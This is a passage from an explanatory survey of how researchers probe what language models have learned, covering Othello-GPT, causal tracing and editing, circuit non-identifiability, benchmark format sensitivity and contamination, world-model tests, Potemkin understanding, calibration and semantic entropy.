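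With a simple enough task, researchers can rule out memorisation by the probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes networks that track whether a count is odd or even. Probes read the answer from their activations with at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50%. The information was certainly there, but it could be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use. To find out, researchers have to change that information in the activations.

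### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did this with a model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or any indication that there was a board, and learned to predict the next square.

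After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. It had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that begin with one particular move, which make up about a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so on an untrained copy of the network. A probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer. On the untrained copy, the same kind of probe got about 25% wrong, so the probe probably wasn't working out the board from the list of moves by itself.

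To test whether the model used the board, they changed it:

1. Run the model on part of a game and read the board with the probe.
2. Choose one square to change, for example from white to black.
3. Adjust the activations in small steps until the probe reads the new board. If x stands for the activations and α for the size of the step, each step is x ← x − α × (gradient of the probe's loss on the new board).
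4. Let the next layer run, then adjust its activations too, because the later layers otherwise partly restore the old board.
5. Compare the moves that the model now predicts with the moves that are legal on the new board.

Over 1,000 positions, the predictions from before the change averaged 2.68 errors when judged by the new board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. After the change, they averaged 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have seen those boards in training, so this is strong evidence that it used a representation of the board to choose its moves.

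Even so, the first description of that representation was misleading. Li and colleagues concluded that it was "nonlinear in an essential way". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) examined the same weights and found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. That player changes every turn, so a probe for black and white has to combine each disc's "mine" or "yours" label with whose turn it is. The intervention had worked anyway, which showed that information about the board affected the moves, but not that the model stored the board in the researchers' terms.

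Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found something similar in other networks. They trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy. But Othello is unusually easy to study because a short program can compute the correct board for every position. No such program exists for checking what a model has learned about medicine.

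### Locating a fact and editing it

Facts such as the location of the Space Needle are a step closer to what people want to know about language models. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where in a model such a fact is. In one example, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers:

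tracing effect = p(Seattle, with noise and restored layers) − p(Seattle, with noise)

If restoring certain layers brings "Seattle" back, those layers carried the information. Averaged over many facts, the effects were largest in the early and middle layers. The same researchers used this result to choose where to apply their editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in another city.

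Locating facts in a model, changing the weights there and getting a different answer looks like confirmation that the location was right. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each one at several layers. Many of the facts seemed to be outside the layers that people usually edited. If location matters, editing a fact should work best at the layers where tracing finds it.

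The tracing effect explained only 1.6% of the variation in how well the edits worked, while the choice of layer explained 94.7%, regardless of which fact was edited. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits even worked slightly worse on facts with a strong tracing effect at that layer.

One reason is that the edits nearly always worked. ROME reached at least 96% of the largest possible change at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and several other editing methods. The tracing effect still explained at most about 3% more of the variation. They suggest that each layer adds to what earlier layers have computed, so an edit at one layer can override information that comes from another. Causal tracing may therefore be right about where the information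 is without showing where to edit the model to change an answer. The study covered only short English prompts and models that are small by current standards.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a similar problem with truthfulness. They studied a model with 7 billion weights and 1,024 attention heads, the separate units within its attention layers. Earlier researchers had used probes to find heads that seemed to represent truth, and had made the model more truthful by changing 16 of them. The same kind of change worked much less well on random heads, which seems to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

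But the comparison favoured the chosen heads, because researchers used the same activations to select the heads and to design the change. Wang and Veitch then trained the best change they could find for each set of heads. Random sets now worked as well as the chosen set, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model for truthfulness. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were enough on their own, although probes had done poorly on all five. The experiment covered only one model and one concept, but it is a good reason not to treat a successful edit as proof that researchers have found where a model represents something.

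### When several explanations pass

A circuit explanation describes the steps of a computation, not just its location. A network that should answer yes when exactly one of two switches is on could check that at least one is on and then exclude the case where both are. It could also check for "only the left one" and "only the right one", and answer yes to either. Both methods give the same answers for all four switch settings, so we can't tell from the output which one the network uses. The intermediate steps differ, so we might expect to find out by looking inside.

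Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tried this with networks that compute logical functions of this sort and are small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour and several interpretations of the same circuit. More than one algorithm passed the intervention tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network. Researchers call this non-identifiability because the evidence doesn't identify a single explanation. Nobody knows how much worse or better it is in large models, which have many more parts to build explanations from but also much more behaviour for an explanation to match.

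Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a related problem in causal abstraction, one of the strictest tests. A researcher writes down an algorithm and a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. If changing a variable has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm, the algorithm counts as a description of the network. They prove that if the map can be as complicated as you like, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Passing the test is then no evidence that the description is right, because the map itself can perform the computation attributed to the network, much as a powerful probe can learn its task even if the model has not.

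Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. That makes the test somewhat informative, but only if the network stores its features linearly, and the history of Othello-GPT shows that this can be hard to determine.

When two explanations agree on every possible input, as the two methods for the switches do, either one can predict the answer, and it often doesn't matter which is right. But two explanations of a language model may agree on every prompt that researchers have tried and disagree on the next one. Joshi and colleagues recommend saying which explanations the evidence can't distinguish and what further test would separate them. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

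Finding even one good circuit can be hard. Researchers often want the smallest set of parts that can produce a behaviour. A network with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ possible sets, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. Many search problems can be solved without checking every possibility, but Adolfi and colleagues prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) that many versions of this one have no method that is fast on every network, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. For many versions, even an approximate answer is hard to find.

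These results concern the worst case, so a few contrived networks are enough to make a problem hard. Engineers routinely solve large scheduling problems that are just as hard in theory, because real schedules have structure that a program can exploit. Trained networks may also have helpful structure, and Adolfi and colleagues found that some less demanding questions about circuits can be answered quickly. But the proofs rule out a general method with a guarantee, so when a program returns a small circuit, a smaller or quite different one may still exist.

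### Predicting what a model will do next

An explanation of a model's internals would be more convincing if it predicted how the model behaves on inputs unlike those researchers used to find the explanation. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tests this with hundreds of small transformers trained on the same artificial task. More than one rule fitted the training examples. For example, a model could learn to check that brackets nest properly, or just that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, and only new examples would reveal the difference. Models whose attention followed the hierarchical structure of the training examples were more likely to apply a hierarchical rule to new ones.

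Oddly, the attention pattern was a useful sign of what the model had learned even when removing it showed that the model didn't depend on it to apply the rule. So an association can predict well even where an intervention has no effect.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses interventions to find internal variables that language models rely on in tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. Huang and colleagues then used those variables to predict whether the model would answer correctly. On unfamiliar inputs, this worked better than methods that ignored the causes of the model's answers. The results come from tasks where researchers already had a good idea of the possible rules or variables.

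Results on harder problems are less encouraging. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it, for example with different numbers. Guessing is right half the time. In early tests on one model with 8 billion weights, a probe of its activations was right about 58% of the time, with an uncertainty of 7.5 points. A classifier based on signs of the model's confidence reached 69%, but confidence reveals little about how the model solved the problem. Both methods were simple baselines, and competitors may do far better.

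### Models built to be understood

All these difficulties come from explaining a model after training it. Some researchers prefer to build models whose explanation is part of how they compute. Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, interviews the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who has long argued for this approach. Rudin once worked on predicting faults in New York's power grid from messy records, some dating back to the 1880s. Her black-box models recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and the corrected versions were more accurate than the black boxes.

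Rudin says this is common in lending, criminal justice and medicine, where the outcomes are so noisy that the data can't support a complicated model. Many models then fit about equally well, and usually some of them are simple. She calls these models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A variable that matters in one of these models may not matter in another, so examining one model doesn't show which variables matter in general.

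Her argument is strong for a table of loan applications and weaker for text from the web. Nobody has found a short list of rules that predicts the next word nearly as well as a large network does. Researchers have instead tried to make language models easier to understand by constraining how a large network computes.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), researchers at OpenAI forced nearly all of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuits that could do simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can follow each step of the circuit for this task, which detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and uses attention to copy that information to the end.

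OpenAI's researchers estimate that such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model with the same ability. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they explained the model's behavior on only a handful of chosen tasks.

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, reports a much lower cost for a different design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Before training it, they used software to compile a list of more than 33,000 concepts and label over a trillion tokens of text with them. The model then learned to predict these concepts as well as the missing words. Just before the output, it expresses its activations as a sum of concepts, plus a part for whatever the list doesn't cover.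 The score of each possible next token is therefore a sum as well:

score of a token = contributions of the listed concepts + contribution of everything else

If "dose" scores 4.0, the medicine concept might contribute 2.5, chemistry 0.5 and everything else 1.0. This breakdown is exact for the last step, and removing the medicine concept lowers the score by exactly 2.5.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concept module makes up 4% of its weights. In experiments over a thousandfold range of computation, the loss in performance stayed small and did not grow with scale, while more of the prediction went through the concepts. These are the company's own figures. The other models also used different data, so the benchmark comparison doesn't isolate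 how much the design itself lowers performance.

The design also leaves much unexplained. The contribution of "everything else" has no labels. The concepts come in only after an ordinary transformer has processed the text, so the sum shows that medicine contributed 2.5 but not how the transformer determined that the text was about medicine. A user can see which concepts affected an answer and turn them up or down, but the computation that selects them is about as opaque as in any other model.

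### Understanding everything, or enough for the job

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Mechanistic interpretability has traditionally aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks, as in Cammarata's hope of solving the neurons like a crossword. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues argue for a more modest approach, in which researchers start from a practical goal, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and judge methods by how well they do on that task. If a plain probe works better than a list of features, as it did for harmful requests, researchers should use the probe.

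Testing a probe on a measurable task, such as catching harmful requests, avoids many of the problems above. As long as the probe keeps catching those requests, it doesn't matter whether its explanation is unique or whether researchers have found the one true location of a concept. A measurable task also makes obvious the failures that researchers can miss when they judge features by how sensible they look.

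Joshi and colleagues object that success on the chosen task is useful only if it carries over to the real goal. Two detectors with equal test scores can perform differently on a new kind of request, and the scores don't show which one will fail. Joshi and colleagues think researchers need to know what a detector responds to in order to predict when it will stop working. Nanda would presumably test the detector on more kinds of request instead, which takes less work and has a better record so far.

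The pragmatic approach seems right for someone who already knows which failure to look for. It helps less if someone wants a list of what a model has learned, including things nobody thought to test for. A full account of the network could provide that list, but so far people can trace circuits from beginning to end only for simple tasks like closing a quotation mark.

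## What does a test score show about what a model has learned?

Except for simple skills, such as closing a quotation mark, people mostly find out what a model has learned by testing it. They give it a benchmark, which is a set of questions with known answers, and report the percentage it gets right.

A tester can show that a model is able to answer a question by finding one prompt that reliably gets the right answer, but showing that it can't would mean ruling out every other prompt that might have worked. A model may fail because of the wording or layout of the question, or because it had no room to reason before answering. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) describes an earlier finding that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt could greatly improve scores on reasoning tasks. Anyone who tested those models without the phrase would have underestimated them.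 Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's best performance.

A right answer on a test doesn't show how the model reached it. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* gives an example from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses pairs of nearly identical sentences and is meant to require common sense. In one pair, changing "removed" to "repaired" changes what a pronoun refers to from a tree to a roof. Web text mentions repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees, so a model trained on it can pick the right answer from word statistics alone.

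### The same question in another format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much the layout of a prompt matters. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and tried ten formats for each. A format might have "Passage:" or "PASSAGE:", a line break or a pair of bars between fields, and options numbered (A) or [I]. The instructions had the same meaning throughout, and the worked examples in the prompt stayed the same. For each task and model they calculated

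spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

The median spread in scores between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. Scores still varied with format in larger models, with more worked examples and after instruction tuning. Testing more than ten formats could have widened the spreads but not narrowed them.

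Format could also change which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion- or 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. The usual margin of error covers only the choice of questions, so a larger test set would not have solved the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the similar point that rerunning the same prompt template shows whether a result is repeatable, but researchers have to vary the template to learn whether the result depends on it.

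*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to prompt format than GPT-3.5, though still sensitive. Both models are now old. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a test of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports a newer test, with 140,000 answers from four models. The researchers varied the instructions for how to present an answer and found that some models were much more sensitive than others. Much of the difference came from whether the scoring program could read the answers. If unreadable answers count as wrong, then

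measured accuracy = share of answers the program can read × accuracy among those answers

Suppose a model gets 90% of its readable answers right, but one format makes 30% of its answers unreadable. If unreadable answers count as wrong, its score falls to 63%, although what the model has learned may not have changed.

### Questions the model has already seen

A score can also be too high. If test questions or their answers were in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may remember an answer it couldn't have worked out. Elazar and colleagues found questions from well-known benchmarks in public training sets.

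As a precaution, developers usually search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test, and delete the matches. This misses paraphrases. Suppose a test contains the problem "A baker makes 24 rolls and sells a third of them before noon. How many are left?" A web page might read "By lunchtime a third of the baker's two dozen rolls had gone, leaving sixteen." The page contains the answer, but the longest run of words it shares with the problem is "a third of". If developers searched for matches that short, they would delete a great deal of harmless text.

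A more direct way to check whether a model has memorised a test is to write new questions. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models did about equally well on both. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult.

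GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, kept the old problems but changed the names and numbers. Its creators made 50 versions of a 100-question test and reported that models' scores varied between versions and were usually lower than on the original questions. Critics replied that chance alone would produce much of this variation. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is

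√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

Even if changing the names and numbers made no difference to the model, we would expect its scores over 50 versions to range from about 71% to 89% by chance. A lower average is less likely to be due to chance, but the new numbers may have made the sums harder.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems taken from open-source Python projects, was for a time the standard test of programming ability. The model receives the code and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had found two faults, one that made scores too low and another that made them too high.

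OpenAI audited 138 coding-benchmark problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). For 49 of these, the hidden tests required details of one particular solution. In one case the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. For another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with. But even if every other problem is sound, the 82 faulty ones are 16% of the total.

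The second fault was contamination. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the original fix, and had it try to get those details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the fix or exact parts of the description for at least some problems, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI did not report how many problems were contaminated, so nobody can adjust the scores for them. The experiment also doesn't show how often the models relied on memory when solving problems normally.

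Memory helps a model more when the tests are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had such a parameter. A good programmer who had never seen the finished project would probably have failed.

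OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but a second audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so the best models must have passed some of them. One reason is that some tests accepted incomplete fixes, so a pass on this benchmark doesn't always show that the model solved the problem.

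### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Even if a benchmark has no contamination and no faulty marking, a high score may not show what people take it to show. For example, a model that gives good directions between any two corners of Manhattan may not have learned the street map, though a person who could do this probably would know it.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented each taxi journey as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest", and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. All three nearly always predicted a legal turn, and at least 96% of their complete routes were possible on the real streets. The first model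 found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Predicting a legal next move can be easy, though. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that has learned nothing about the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

So Vafa and colleagues looked further ahead. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both, and a model with a correct map should accept the same ones. The two models trained on shortest routes rarely did, and the random-walk model did about half the time. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Some streets ran in impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers to cross their neighbours.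 When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much closer to Manhattan, so occasional random errors couldn't explain the impossible streets.

In a further test, each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another legal turn, forcing a detour. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. A typical journey had just under 40 turns, so only about a third of journeys would have included a detour, and the model must have failed on most of those. The random-walk model did far better: 74% of its routes were valid even when three-quarters of the turns were random detours.

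Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same models and came to a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks, which they found had a good map and was using it. They could read its current location from its activations almost perfectly. When they changed the stored location to a corner next to the destination, the model made the turn that was correct from that corner in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they used random corners.

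| Model trained on | Score for accepting the same continuations (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with 75% hostile detours | Corners that Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 51% | 99.6% |

In a hostile detour, the researchers replaced the model's turn with the legal turn it considered least likely.

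According to Beckmann and colleagues, the random-walk model fails because it loses track of its position. It represents more than 4,500 corners with overlapping directions, the superposition described earlier. On long and unusual journeys, the signal for the current corner weakens, and the model may act as if it were at a different one. The journeys used to draw the strange map were typically 32 moves from start to destination, while those in training were about 9. In the test of continuations, the model had correctly placed both routes at the same corner in all 146 pairs the researchers examined, including 94 that counted as failures. Strengthening the signal for the correct corner raised the score on this test from 0.52 to 0.69, so losing track of position explains part of the failure but perhaps not all of it.

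The original conclusion still looks right for the two models trained on shortest routes, which also did badly on the internal tests, but the random-walk model's outputs were misleading. This is a problem for anyone who relies on behaviour alone, because all three models seemed to have a map on the next-turn test and seemed to lack one on the later tests.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment with physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also explains much else, such as how objects fall. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen.

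The researchers fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point, to find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's law. A model that already represented gravity should have needed few examples to learn this. But this model predicted the forces poorly, and its predictions followed a nonsensical law that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The researchers argue that how a model generalises from a little new data shows what it had learned before, much as a physicist and a layman would draw different conclusions from the same few measurements.

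*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to choices in the model's design. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the model's representation of space was distorted, so it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

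The model could also see a long record of each orbit, which let it fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Newton's method needs only the last two positions. For a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

where the acceleration comes from the sun's gravity at the current position. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training and let the model see only the recent past, they found representations of the Newtonian force inside it. With a long record, the model fitted ellipses instead.

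A transformer can therefore learn something like Newton's law, but good predictions of orbits don't show that it has. Liu and colleagues also knew which law they were looking for, so they could adjust the model's design until it learned that law. Developers of a model trained on the web have no such guide for most of what it might learn.

### Potemkin understanding

The taxi and orbit models were small and trained for one purpose. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) made a related argument about chatbots in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Developers often test chatbots with exams written for people. A short exam works for people because they misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and also write bad haikus. If someone defines a haiku correctly, we can reasonably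 assume they would recognise one.

A model might define a concept correctly and still misuse it in ways that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only house fronts. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't rhyme, and then correctly labels them as not rhyming.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of the concept, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. For recognising examples, the paper gives a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. Guessing is right half the time on these yes-or-no questions,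 so the models were wrong in about 28% of cases.

One critic, in the LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the researchers did not measure how often people fail the same tasks. This is a serious gap, because plenty of students can recite a definition and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but the examples don't show how often people fail. The critic also halves all three failure rates to undo the scaling, although only the rate for recognising examples was scaled. Even with the lower figures, the critic accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly.

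In another test, each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged its own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini less than 2%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we shouldn't apply these rates to current ones. Whatever the rates, an exam designed to catch human misunderstandings may miss those of any model that goes wrong in other ways.

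### When a model seems not to know something

Showing that a model lacks some knowledge is hard for the same reason as showing that it can't do something. A refusal shows only that the model didn't answer that prompt. A wrong answer is somewhat better evidence, but Gekhman and colleagues found signs that models contained facts they had failed to produce in 1,000 attempts.

Developers sometimes try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, such as dangerous biology. In a process called unlearning, they train the finished model further so that it stops answering questions on the subject correctly but keeps its other abilities. Its score on those questions may fall to the level of guessing, yet researchers have often found that brief retraining brings much of the knowledge back. In those cases, much of the information was still in the weights, and unlearning had mostly changed whether the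 model used it.

Retraining can also teach a model new facts, so researchers need a way to tell recovery from new learning. They can retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others. If it can then answer questions about facts that are outside the retraining data and don't follow from it, it must have had them already. Researchers can also compare it with a model that never saw the material, such as the filtered models O'Brien and colleagues trained. If it learns the subject much faster than that model does, some of the knowledge was probably still there. If a serious attempt at retraining doesn't bring the knowledge back, that is fairly good evidence that it is gone, though a longer or better-chosen round of retraining might still recover some of it.

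## Can the model report what it knows and how it answers?

Retraining a model to find out whether it lacks a fact is slow, but anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is of an answer and how it got there. Researchers can check the reported confidence by grading many answers. The model's account of its method is harder to check, because the process took place in its activations. A model could be good at one kind of report and bad at the other.

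### Confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence and six are right. Its accuracy is 60%, so it was overconfident by 20 percentage points. To summarise many answers, researchers sort them into bins by stated confidence and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

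If the same model gives ten more answers at 60% confidence, and six of those are right too, the second bin has no gap. The error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. Real estimates need far more answers, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get six or fewer out of ten right at 80% confidence about 12% of the time.

A model can have no calibration error and still be unhelpful. If it is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%, its confidence doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong. The Brier score accounts for this by averaging (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The ten answers at 80% score 0.28. At 60% they would have scored 0.24, and a model that gave 100% to the six right answers and 0% to the four wrong ones would score 0.

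*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) measured a model's confidence in two ways. In the first, the model writes an answer and is then asked whether that answer is true, and the probability of the word "True" is taken as its confidence. In the second, a small classifier attached to the model predicts what share of the model's attempts at a question will be right. According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), this early work showed that models can express calibrated confidence when suitably prompted.

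Post-training can make a model's probabilities less well calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's probabilities were well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, but much less so after post-training. This makes sense, because the pretraining loss penalises a model for giving a token too much or too little probability, while reinforcement learning mostly rewards it for producing the preferred answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) recounts that, in models trained on human feedback, the confidence a model states in words can be better calibrated than its token probabilities, though it is still too high. Small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion weights, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

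Larger models do better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 commercial models, including several from early 2026, 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. Some questions needed exact arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and others asked for a particular word in a famous book. A quarter were meant to be unanswerable, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 0.367.

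ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare these scores with 0.1875, which a model would get by guessing among four options and admitting it with a confidence of 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. But the Brier score mixes calibration with difficulty. A perfectly calibrated model that is 60% sure of everything scores 0.24, also worse than the guesser, so a score above 0.1875 doesn't prove miscalibration. A score above 0.25 does, because no perfectly calibrated model can exceed it, and Flash-Lite was far above. The best model wasn't perfectly calibrated either. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, which is usually the safer direction to be wrong in.

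A model can contain a better estimate of whether it is right than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in models' activations that predicts fairly well whether an answer is right. A second direction, almost at right angles to the first, controls the stated confidence. Pushing the stated confidence toward the internal estimate made the stated confidence much better calibrated, so at least some of the overconfidence comes from how the model reports its estimate.

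### Asking the same question ten times

Someone who can't look at the activations and doesn't trust the stated confidence can check whether the model gives the same answer twice. Comparing the words isn't enough, since "Lyon" and "He was born in Lyon" are the same answer. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that compares meanings, called semantic entropy:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks each token.
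2. Use a language model to check, for each pair of answers, whether each implies the other. Put answers that do into one group.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group, most simply as its share of the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy, −(sum over groups of p × log p).

Suppose a model is asked ten times where a composer was born, and five answers mean Lyon, three mean Marseille and two mean Nice. The semantic entropy is 1.03, using natural logarithms, and the user has good reason to check. If all ten answers mean Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0, however differently the model phrases them. Entropy calculated on the exact wording of those same ten answers could be as high as 2.30.

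Lyon can be the wrong answer even when the entropy is 0. If the composer was born in Nantes but most web pages about the composer give Lyon, the model may answer "Lyon" every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and they don't claim that it catches consistent errors. A user who relied on it would be most misled by the errors the model repeats most consistently. The method also needs several answers to every question, which takes more computation than asking once.

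### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To check a model's account of how it reached an answer, researchers need independent evidence of what it did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gathered such evidence for simple sums in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used attribution graphs, diagrams that trace how features lead to an answer, to follow Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model estimated the total from the rough sizes of the numbers. In parallel, it found the last digit with something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Only one number in the nineties ends in 5, so the two results together gave 95.

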